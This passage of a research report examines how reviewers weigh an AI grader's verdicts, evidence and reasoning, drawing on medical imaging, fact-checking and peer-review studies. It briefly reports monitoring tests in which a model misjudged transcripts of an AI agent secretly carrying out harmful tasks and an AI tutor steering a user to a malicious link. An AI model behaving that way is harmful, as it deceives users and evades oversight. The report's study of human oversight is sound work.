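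*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a study of 223 healthcare professionals that included an unaided baseline. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision much more likely, but incorrect advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. A warning may not prevent this. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, another review, cites evidence that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect advice even when told that the system was unreliable.

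More recent experiments separate the two kinds of error. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63.3% of readings both with and without AI. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

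Experience gave less protection against errors of omission. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Such cancers are much rarer in real screening than in this test, so the result doesn't show how often the AI's misses would lead readers to overlook cancers in practice.

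The same readers did not make more errors of commission. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had marked as suspicious, they correctly cleared 39% with AI, up from 21% without it. One possible reason is that each mark had a score, and low scores may have reassured them. The system displayed any mark that scored 10 or more out of 100, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy case whose marks scored only 10 and 35. Six of the ten readers flagged a spot on it without AI, and two did with AI. But everyone read the cases without AI first, so some of the change could come from seeing them a second time.

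Reviewers of a safety case could make the same kind of omission. If a grader lists four weaknesses, reviewers will probably check those four, and they may pay less attention to a fifth that the grader missed than if they had seen no list.

It is not clear how much of this is specific to machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made people significantly less accurate whichever label it had. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were more willing to overturn a mistaken first reading when it came from an AI. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after a mistaken AI reading as after a mistaken human one.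 Overall, however, the AI raised more false alarms, and final accuracy was lower after an AI first reading (80.8%) than after a human one (85.0%).

### Reduced effort

A reviewer who expects the grader to find the problems may look less carefully. Taib and colleagues tracked their readers' eyes to test this. On the cancers the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze on a point 0.44 times a second, down from 0.47 without AI. This drop of about 6% seems too small to explain by itself why the detection rate fell by almost half. The readers may have looked at many of the same places and judged them differently.

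AI support can also direct attention to the right places. In an experiment reported in Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes*, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. They detected cancer more accurately with AI, without a measurable change in reading time. According to RSNA (2025), the radiological society that published the study, the AI helped them focus more on suspicious areas. Where reviewers look may therefore matter more than how long they look. If so, an organisation can't rule out over-reliance by checking that its reviewers still spend the usual time on each case.

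Reduced effort can also show up as unearned confidence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output and explained any changes. They gave mixed reasons for changing a rating, and sometimes the AI had pointed to a finding they had overlooked. But when they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A safety board that counts changed verdicts would miss these changes in confidence, even though a more confident reviewer may argue harder for the same conclusion.

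### Overconfidence in one's own reading

Reviewers can also give a good grader too little weight. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) summarises research finding that people typically move towards another person's advice but stay too close to their own first judgement.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to a large language model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. This suggests that the physicians who had the model could have done much better by relying on it more, at least on cases like these.

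Radiologists in a Swedish screening trial also seem to have discounted an AI's warnings. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) compares mammograms flagged by an AI system with those flagged by a radiologist. Radiologists discussed the flagged cases and decided which women to recall for further tests. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that they recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by a single radiologist, but only 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone. Yet 22% of the recalled women in the AI group had cancer, compared with 3.4% in the other group. The radiologists seem to have wanted much stronger evidence before acting on the AI's flags. Or they may just have been good at picking out its few true alarms, which the researchers planned to check by counting the cancers that later appeared in women who had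 not been recalled.

The people who were surest of themselves were not the ones who revised their answers least in one large experiment, contrary to what the word "overconfidence" suggests. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 Americans looked at photographs of faces and stated the probability that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and they could revise their answer. The label was close to a bare verdict because it came with no probability or reasons.

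On average, participants moved seven percentage points towards the label. They moved most when they were nearly certain and the label contradicted them, less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when they were nearly certain and the label agreed with them. Someone who applied Bayes' rule with a fixed likelihood ratio would move more when unsure than when nearly certain and contradicted. With the ratio of 8 to 3 from the biology example, a reviewer at 50% should move 23 points, to 73%, while one at 5% should move only seven, to 12%.

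Half of the participants were also told how the AI was trained and how accurate it was, including how often it gave each label to people over and under 21, but the same pattern appeared in both groups. If safety reviewers behave similarly, a contradicting verdict will sway the most certain reviewers more than it should, and showing the grader's error rates beside it won't fix that. However, people guess ages quickly and have little invested in their answers, so a specialist who has spent a week on a safety case may be harder to persuade.

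### A large experiment with no average gain

The most detailed study of how experts use an AI's judgement is *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In it, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients. The AI, an image classifier called CheXpert, gave the probability of each condition.

Radiologists in the experiment always saw the X-ray. In a two-by-two design, the researchers varied whether they also saw the AI's prediction and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. Most participants read different patients in each of the four conditions, but one group of 33 read every patient in all four, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers. These radiologists moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only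 in an earlier session, so the anchoring effect did not last, at least in this setting.

A condition counted as present if five chest specialists gave it an average probability above 50%. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and the researchers calculated that the best possible combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own reading would be more accurate than 86% of them.

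The radiologists did not achieve that gain. When they saw the AI's prediction, their estimates moved about 18% closer to it, but their average accuracy did not improve and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, but they did not combine it well with the prediction.

Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. The prediction helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and hurt when the AI gave a probability in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure, and hurt those who had been confident that the condition was absent. There were too few cases in which the AI was confident that a condition was present to say much about them.

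Agarwal and colleagues explain these results with a version of Bayes' rule that allows for two mistakes:

log(posterior odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

A perfect reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1 and calculates the likelihood ratio given what she has already seen. The researchers estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight compared with their own. In the biology example, a reviewer with *b* = 0.26 who starts from even odds would move to only 56% after the "unsupported" verdict, instead of 73%.

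The second mistake, signal dependence neglect, is treating the AI's evidence as independent of one's own when the two overlap. The radiologists and the AI used the same X-rays, but the radiologists revised their estimates as if the AI's predictions were based on separate evidence.

### Why overlapping evidence can make a verdict harmful

If a reviewer weighs her own evidence correctly and her only mistake is to underweight the verdict, seeing it can't leave her worse off. She moves in the right direction but stops too soon, so if the verdict changes her decision, it would have changed a perfect reasoner's too. Overweighting can do harm because it can carry her past the right answer, but the radiologists on average did not overweight the AI. Neglecting the overlap can also make her overshoot, or even move her in the wrong direction.

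Suppose a reviewer has read the trial paper on novices and thinks the biology claim is 90% likely to be false. The grader has read the same paper and gives a 60% chance that it is false. If half of all such claims are false and the grader is well calibrated, its 60% is, on its own, mild evidence against the claim, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the reviewer treats it as new evidence, she multiplies her odds of 9 to 1 by 1.5 and raises her estimate to 93%.

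But if the claim were false, a paper that looks so damning to her should have received a much harsher verdict. Suppose that among claims that look this bad to her, the grader gives a verdict of 60% to 10% of the false ones and 40% of the true ones. The correct ratio is then 1 to 4, and she should come down to 69%. The mild verdict suggests that she may have misread the paper, but she has taken it as confirmation. If she also underweights the grader, as the radiologists did, she moves up only to 91%, which is a smaller mistake but still in the wrong direction.

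The radiologists made this mistake when the AI gave a condition a probability between 20% and 60%. On average, they raised their own estimates when correct reasoning would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues then grouped all the readings by what would happen if a radiologist treated the AI as independent, and measured how the AI's prediction changed the average error in each group. Errors range from 0 to 1 and average 0.22.

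| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Measured change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, without going too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Underweighting alone would have reduced the error in every group, so this is good evidence that neglecting the overlap caused the harm. The formula is less certain, partly because the researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis. Kovach and colleagues also fitted a version of the formula to their own data and found that two other models predicted people's revisions better, because the formula implies that people who are nearly certain revise very little. The measured effects of the AI on accuracy don't depend on which model is right.

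Overlap is probably an even bigger problem in safety reviews than in radiology. The radiologists had a clinical history that the AI did not have, whereas a reviewer and a grader of the biology claim may have read the same paper. A list of the documents the grader used would at least show reviewers how much of its evidence they already have.

### How people can follow too much and too little

Dratsch and colleagues found radiologists who followed wrong AI suggestions, while Agarwal and colleagues found radiologists who underweighted a good AI. Part of the difference is how each team defined reliance. Dratsch and colleagues looked at what happened when the suggestion was wrong, whereas Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave the AI compared with the ideal. The same decision can therefore count as over-reliance under the first definition and underweighting under the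 second.

For example, suppose half of similar patients have a condition, and a radiologist puts this patient's chance of having it at 50%. The patient doesn't have it, but the AI puts the chance at 95%. If the AI is well calibrated and her evidence doesn't overlap with the AI's, she should move to 95%. With a weight of 0.26, she moves only to 68%. Although she underweights the AI, its error still moves her past 50% and leads her to the wrong diagnosis.

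*Do People Follow AI Advice?* cites evidence that people also only slightly adjust the weight they give an algorithm's forecast to reflect how informative it is compared with their own. A reviewer who gives every verdict a weight of 0.4 relies too little on a grader that deserves 0.8 and too much on one that deserves 0.1. The first results of the Swedish screening trial raised this concern. AuntMinnie reports that radiologists tended to agree with the AI too much when it flagged a case wrongly and too little when it was right.

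*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when a system's output is harder to check. Deferring makes sense when the grader is good at hard questions, but questions that are hard for the reviewer are often hard for the grader too.

Inexperienced people are usually easier to mislead, though they also have more to gain. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a similar split in breast screening, where an AI workflow helped general radiologists but made no significant difference for breast specialists. However, Agarwal and colleagues cite later analyses of the data from the 227 radiologists, in which neither experience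 nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who gained from the AI. Radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more.

The order in which radiologists saw the AI's output and made their own assessments may also explain some of the difference. Radiologists in the mammography experiment saw a suggestion while making their assessment, whereas those in the Swedish trial, when discussing a case that only the AI had flagged, knew that no radiologist had flagged it. But Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that order affected the quality of diagnoses in their experiment.

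### When nobody can say who was right

Even in medicine, it can be hard to tell whether a person was right to overrule an AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines how radiologists use an AI system that looks for blood clots in the lungs. When radiologists had overruled the AI and diagnosed a clot, they and the AI agreed in 54% of follow-up scans that there was no clot. The AI may have been right the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

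Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by using the averaged opinion of five specialists, and they explicitly define "accuracy" as agreement with that opinion. The results held when they used only cases where the specialists' average was clearly above or below 50%. For a disputed safety claim, the average of such a panel would depend on which side had more members, so a reviewer who moved away from it would not necessarily have made a mistake.

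Calculating the weight of advice doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so an organisation can still measure how far its reviewers move, and how much of that movement is due to the verdict rather than the evidence. For example, the two graders of the biology claim reached opposite verdicts from the same paper. A safety board could give all its reviewers that paper, then show a random half the verdict "supported" and the other half "not supported". Both verdicts are genuine, so the board wouldn't have to invent a false one. If the two groups reach very different conclusions, the bare verdict is changing minds on a question that the evidence doesn't settle. The board would then know how much its conclusion depends on the choice of grader, though not which group was right.

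## Which parts of the grader's output to show

An organisation can show reviewers some parts of a grader's output, such as its searches, quotations or reasoning, and hold back the rest. The most detailed experiments on this choice are in Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which gave different groups of people different parts of an automated fact-checker's output.

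### What a reviewer can check

The fact-checker judges single sentences from a chatbot's answers. It splits each sentence into its factual claims, searches the web, selects word-for-word quotations, explains what they imply for each claim and gives a verdict. In one sample output, about whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, the verdict is "accurate", with 95% confidence.

The search results show a reviewer where the grader looked. One of its queries was "strawberries good source of vitamin C", which is more likely to turn up pages that agree with the claim than pages that don't. A reviewer who notices this can search again with different wording. She can also see which results the grader didn't use.

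With the selected evidence, the reviewer can check whether each quotation is genuine, comes from a decent source and bears on the claim. Two of the quotations here say that adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day and that 100 g of strawberries contains 58.8 mg. A third says that the vitamin C content generally ranges from 5 to 50 mg.

The reasoning connects the quotations to the verdict, so a reviewer can check it for a bad step. In the sample, it uses the 58.8 mg figure and omits the lower range, although at 5 mg a 100 g portion would supply only an eighth of the daily need. The verdict may well still be right, but someone who read only the reasoning would not know that the sources disagreed. Reasoning also tends to reveal the verdict. A reviewer who reads "multiple sources confirm" can infer that the verdict is "accurate", so hiding the verdict would achieve little.

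If the grader shows only its verdict, the reviewer can compare it with her own view but has nothing to check. A confidence figure can help her decide how closely to look, provided the grader is well calibrated. Jain and colleagues calculated their confidence figure by running the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, discarding badly formatted outputs and taking the share of the rest that agreed with the most common verdict. For factual sentences, this share tracked accuracy fairly well.

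The confidence score could be badly misleading on a disputed claim, because it measures how consistently the model gives the same answer. For example, the grader that lets the biology claim stand unless the trial's main outcome shows a significant increase has a rubric that assigns the burden of proof. It would probably return "supported" in all 50 runs and report 100% confidence on a question that specialists still argue about.

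### Ten groups and 280 hard sentences

The experiments used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth. The AI matched the majority label 87.7% of the time, compared with an average of 75.1% for paid online raters with no special training in fact-checking.

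The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on 60.5% of them, less often than people working alone. Jain and colleagues recruited ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, eight saw different parts of the output, and one saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. The table gives the main comparisons.

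| What raters saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict alone | no clear change | higher | lower, but not significantly |
| Verdict and confidence | no clear change | higher | significantly lower |
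| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| All of these plus confidence | no clear change | 84% | significantly lower |
| Two opposed outputs | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

The 45% can be calculated from the other two figures in its row. The paper also gives the unaided accuracy as 69.3% in one place, but only 67.3% is consistent with its separate figures for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

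Raters who saw the reasoning and the verdict together did very well when the AI was right, but worse than chance when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. These raters over-relied on the AI even though the screen warned in several places that the information could be misleading. In a further test, where raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay for accurate work, those who saw the reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong.

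The evidence-only display, which included the search results, was the one form of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong. This is probably because the AI can find the right quotation and misread it, while a rater who sees only the quotation may still read it correctly.

The results support the finding of over-reliance much more strongly than the claim that the evidence-only display is best. The overall gain from 67.3% to 73.3% has a p-value of 0.023, but the researchers compared nine displays with the unaided group, so the gain would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Evidence alone did significantly better than the opposed outputs and the verdict with confidence, but not significantly better than the other displays. The finding of no harm is also imprecise. Judging by the standard errors for similar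 comparisons in the paper, showing the evidence could have lowered accuracy by about five percentage points on the sentences the AI got wrong.

The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later wave, raters from the same pool had become better at the task, and those working unaided got 74.1% of the hard sentences right. Evidence no longer helped them, and the full output with confidence lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. Specialists who review safety claims probably resemble the practised raters more than the beginners, so there is reason to worry about the full output and to expect less from the evidence. But the raters could find most of the facts with a quick search. A grader that has read thousands of pages of test logs may find things that even a specialist would not have time to look for.

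### Leaving the easy cases to the AI

Jain and colleagues combined the displays with confidence-based routing, so people rate only some of the sentences. If the AI's confidence in its verdict on a sentence is above a threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise, people decide.

At a threshold of 62%, the AI judged 1,638 sentences on its own and got about 92% right. The remaining 280 went to unaided raters, whose majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI on the same sentences. Accuracy on the whole set rose from 87.7% with the AI alone to 89.3%. The gain is small because the raters judged only a small share of the sentences.

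When the raters saw the search results and evidence, their majority vote was 84.5% accurate on the 280 sentences, and the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%, higher than either the AI or people achieved alone. However, the unaided votes came from the first wave of raters, while people from the earlier experiments could rate again with the evidence, so some of the improvement may come from practice. In the later wave, with practised raters in both groups, routing reached 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with the evidence. The researchers also chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the figures may be slightly too high.

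Routing goes beyond choosing what to show reviewers, because it removes them from the cases where the grader is confident. A company might accept this for millions of factual sentences that each matter little. A safety board probably wouldn't accept it for the biology claim. The board could still use the grader's confidence to decide where reviewers should spend their time, but only if low confidence identifies the cases the grader is likely to get wrong.

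### A wider test

That condition failed in the case most relevant to this report. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which also had Jain as lead author, tested routing on 1,886 questions about general knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and the people were online fact-checkers.

On the 952 questions in the main test, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the majority vote of human raters was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing scheme reached 69.3%, a gain over the AI alone that was too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing could not have added more than 8.9 percentage points. The AI's confidence also poorly predicted which questions those were.

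On deception tasks, the rater's confidence did not indicate whether its answer was right. In these tasks the rater reads a conversation or a record of an AI agent's work and decides whether the AI is behaving suspiciously, which is much closer to a safety claim than a simple factual question is. Xu and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The best methods scored about 80% on a mixed set of questions, but every method they tried scored about 50% on the deception tasks, which is no better than guessing. On one set of transcripts, some of which showed an AI agent secretly carrying out a harmful task, GPT-5-mini was wrong about 40% of the time while its confidence stayed high. Recalibrating can't fix this, because the raw confidence figures don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

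The researchers also tested a display that falls between evidence and a verdict. For questions on which the AI was unsure, 46 people saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 such questions, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly, where accuracy went from 43.5% to 60.9%.

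When the AI's answer was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but accuracy on these questions was 24.6% with the suggestions and 19.3% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. People got most of these questions wrong even without suggestions, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The 61% figure does show that people often take a suggestion from a list even when none is correct. The researchers also found questions that most people answered correctly unaided but got wrong after seeing the suggestions. Some were tedious, and others were matters of taste, such as interpreting a joke or judging which films are alike. People may follow suggestions on matters of taste because no fact contradicts them. Parts of a safety claim, such as what counts as "material", also have no fact to settle them.

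### Two opposed cases

Showing the best case for each answer is a simple form of debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's mistakes.

The debate group in the DeepMind experiment saw one complete output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was inaccurate. These raters did not over-rely on the AI, but they did no better than unaided raters when it was right. They may have ignored it. The two outputs together were twice as long as the next longest display, and Jain and colleagues had not trained the model to argue both sides, so this was a weak test of debate.

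Jain and colleagues review earlier experiments, which found that debate helps when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Most of the benefit disappears once the judge has the same information, and extra rounds of argument don't restore it. This suggests that debate could help a reviewer who has not read a developer's 300-page safety case, but would help less if the reviewer had read it.

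For a disputed claim, though, a debate could improve a reviewer's understanding of the disagreement as well as accuracy. Suppose a grader wrote the strongest case for and against the biology claim, using the same trial for both. A reviewer would see that the two sides disagree about the burden of proof, which she couldn't have learned from a verdict of "supported" or "not supported". She would still have to decide who should bear that burden.

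### A conference that left out the score

A scientific conference has already tried leaving out an AI's verdict on a large scale. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) added an AI review to all 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 conference, AAAI-26. Each AI review was clearly labelled and joined at least two human reviews. Reviewers normally give a paper a score along with their comments, but the AI review listed strengths and weaknesses without a score or a recommendation to accept or reject. The system worked in stages, checking such things as the paper's mathematics, experiments and place in the literature, then criticised and revised its own draft. It cost less than a dollar per paper.

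AAAI gave more than one reason for leaving scores out of its AI reviews. When it announced the pilot, AAAI (2025) listed omitting numerical ratings as one way to keep human judgement primary. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) describes the AI review as "factual" and leaves subjective judgements to people. In its instructions to reviewers, AAAI said only that the review has no ratings "as an experiment for the pilot program". AAAI did not give anchoring or over-reliance as the reason in any of these three documents.

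The division between facts and judgement makes some sense, because a reviewer can check whether an equation is wrong but not whether the paper is interesting enough to accept. Leaving out the score doesn't make the display neutral, however, because she can more or less infer the verdict from a review that lists two strengths and nine weaknesses.

In a survey after the reviews came out, 13.8% of the responding committee members said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. Yet 46.6% agreed that it had raised concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch. It is tempting to conclude that reviewers took useful facts from the AI and kept their own judgement, but there are several problems with that reading:

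- Respondents chose whether to answer, and people may not notice when something has influenced them.
- More than nine in ten of the committee's responses about AI reviews came from ordinary reviewers, who had by AAAI's rules finished their own reviews before they could see the AI's.
- If a paper failed in the first round, its reviewers saw the AI review only when the decision was out. Senior committee members, who recommend which papers go through, saw it immediately.
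- No papers got an AI review with a score, so there is nothing to compare the 13.8% with.

AAAI could have settled the last point by adding scores to a random tenth of the AI reviews.

Leaving out the score may also have made the AI reviews less useful. Respondents rated them above the human ones for finding technical errors, but complained that they focused too much on minor issues and judged novelty and significance poorly. With a score, readers would at least have known whether the AI considered the nine weaknesses fatal or trivial. As a compromise, the AI could rate the severity of each weakness and give no overall verdict. A safety grader could do the same, and reviewers could then dispute its ratings one by one.

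AAAI plans to revise the system for its 2027 conference in light of the pilot, again without ratings or recommendations. *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* describes a similar restriction at ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service for research on language technology. Reviewers can paste the weaknesses from their draft review into an AI tool and get comments on them, but the tool does not suggest scores.

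### When the evidence leans towards a hidden verdict

When the verdict is hidden, the grader still influences the reviewer because it selected the evidence she sees. A reviewer who knows that the grader rejected a claim can treat its list of documents against the claim with some suspicion, but without the verdict she may assume the list is a fair sample.

In the trial of novices in the biology laboratory, the main outcome showed no benefit from language models, but the results for the smaller steps nearly all favoured them. One evidence-only display might quote the main outcome and another the smaller steps. Both quotations would be accurate, but they could give reviewers different impressions of the paper even though neither display contains a verdict.

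A simplified example illustrates how much slanted selection matters. Suppose there are ten relevant documents, and each independently has a 60% chance of counting against the claim if the claim is false and a 40% chance if it is true. A reviewer initially thinks the claim is 50% likely to be true, and the grader shows her three documents, all of which count against it.

If the grader picked the three documents at random, each multiplies the reviewer's odds that the claim is false by 1.5, and she should raise her probability that it is false to 77%. If the grader instead always looks for three documents against the claim, it would find them 99% of the time when the claim is false and 83% of the time when it is true. Before she considers anything else in the documents, she should then move only to 54%, so mistaking them for a random selection would put her estimate 23 points too high.

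The objection is right that reviewers need to discount slanted evidence, but to do that they need to know how the grader chose the documents, not what verdict it reached. A grader that rejects a claim may have shown a fair sample or a slanted one, and reviewers can't tell which from the word "unsupported".

People also seem unlikely to use the verdict to discount the evidence. In the DeepMind experiment, the evidence came from an output whose verdict matched the AI's overall verdict. When the AI was wrong about a sentence, raters therefore saw quotations from an output that had reached the wrong answer. Raters who saw only the search results and evidence got 64.0% of these sentences right, while those who also saw the reasoning and the verdict got about 45% right. The second group seems to have followed the AI's verdict rather than corrected for it.

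For simple facts, this is good evidence against the objection, though no group saw the evidence and the verdict without the reasoning, so the reasoning may have caused most of the harm. The raters could also search the web themselves, and one reliable page often settles whether a sentence is true. A reviewer of a disputed safety claim can't repeat an eight-week trial and may have no way of knowing what the grader left out, so slanted evidence is probably a bigger danger for her than it was for the raters.

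One remedy is to make the grader show evidence for both sides. In the example, it could show three documents for the claim and three against. But it could do this just as often whether the claim is true or false, so the reviewer should stay at 50% unless she learns more from their contents. If she also learned that seven of the ten documents count against the claim, she should move to about 84%. A two-sided display should therefore include the totals, or it will make lopsided evidence look balanced. Somebody still has to sort the documents into "for" and "against", though, and the biology trial belongs in both. An organisation should also vary which side comes first, at least, because Xu and colleagues noticed that people tended to fix on the first of the two suggested answers and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

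Another remedy is to set the selection rules before the grader starts and show them to the reviewers. For a trial, the rules could require the grader to report the registered main outcome, every secondary outcome and the limitations the researchers acknowledge. For a literature search, they could require queries worded both for and against the claim, with a set number of results from each. Reviewers can then check whether the grader followed the rules.

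Somebody still has to write the rule, and a rule that puts the main outcome first already favours one side of the biology dispute. A strict rule may also exclude an important document that nobody foresaw, while a loose one will show more than reviewers will read. Some selection is necessary for the display to be useful. In the DeepMind experiment, raters who saw all the search results and no selected evidence took the longest, with no measurable gain.

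An organisation could also have one model collect the evidence before another reaches a verdict, so that the first has no verdict to justify. That would deal with deliberate selection of evidence, but the first model could still misunderstand what is relevant. Xu and colleagues found an example when they had GPT-5-mini break questions into smaller ones. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link while they talked about gardening. The model produced ten questions about weeds, ground cover and cats, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A reviewer who saw only those questions and their answers would have had no hint that anything was missing.

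A safety board can check for slant by adapting the earlier test with two opposite verdicts. It would hide both verdicts and show each grader's evidence to a random half of the reviewers. If the two halves reach different conclusions, the selection of evidence has some of the influence on reviewers that the board hoped to prevent by hiding the verdict.

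## When to show the verdict

If an organisation never shows reviewers the verdict, they don't learn what a good grader detected that they missed. The organisation can instead show the verdict after reviewers have formed their own view. The timing affects how the verdict can influence reviewers and what the organisation can measure afterwards.

### Four sequences

Suppose a reviewer of the biology claim has the trial paper, and a grader has returned "not supported". The table compares four procedures.

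| Sequence | What she does | What the organisation records | Where the verdict can influence her | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | Sees the verdict, reads the paper, decides | Her final judgement | What she looks for in the paper and how she weighs it | None |
| Verdict alongside | Reads the paper with the verdict on the same screen, decides | Her final judgement | From the moment she looks at the verdict | None or very little |
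| Judging first | Reads the paper, records a judgement, sees the verdict, keeps or revises her judgement | Two judgements in every case | The revision only | A second look at every case |
| Disagreement-only alert | Reads the paper, records a judgement, sees the verdict only if it contradicts her | Two judgements if they disagree, otherwise one | The revision, and her confidence when no alert appears | A second look at some cases |

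A reviewer who knows the verdict before she opens the paper may go straight to the small numbers in the main outcome and skim the rest. If she records her own judgement before seeing the verdict, she may still change her mind afterwards, but the verdict can't affect what she notices on her first reading.

The second look can be very short. In the age-guessing experiment, Kovach and colleagues measured the time between participants' first and final answers. The median was two seconds when participants were nearly certain, the AI agreed with them, and they kept their answer. A safety reviewer who has to read the grader's reasons would need much longer.

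### Experiments on judging first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an influential experiment that predates today's language models. In it, 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals, offered suggestions with explanations. In some versions of the task, the suggestion appeared at once. In others, participants first had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

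Psychologists call such obstacles to quick judgement cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs also discourage quick judgement. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient. The last row is a rough calculation from the other two.

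| Meals | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The forcing functions reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it, since people without AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. They also seem to have lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing functions, so judging first may have worked no better than a 30-second wait. Participants rated the forcing functions as more complex than immediate suggestions.

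*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's flags and confidence figures together with the X-ray, while the other eight recorded a provisional reading first. The final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings for radiologists who saw its output from the start and 89% for those who judged first. Agreement was bound to be high because most findings are absent from most X-rays. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first.

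Comparing findings near the AI's threshold for flagging gives better evidence of the flags' influence. The AI flagged a finding if its confidence was at least 60%, so findings just above and just below 60% should look much alike on the X-ray. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 48% of the findings just above the threshold and only 20% of those just below. Radiologists who made a judgment before seeing the flags reported 40% and 25%.

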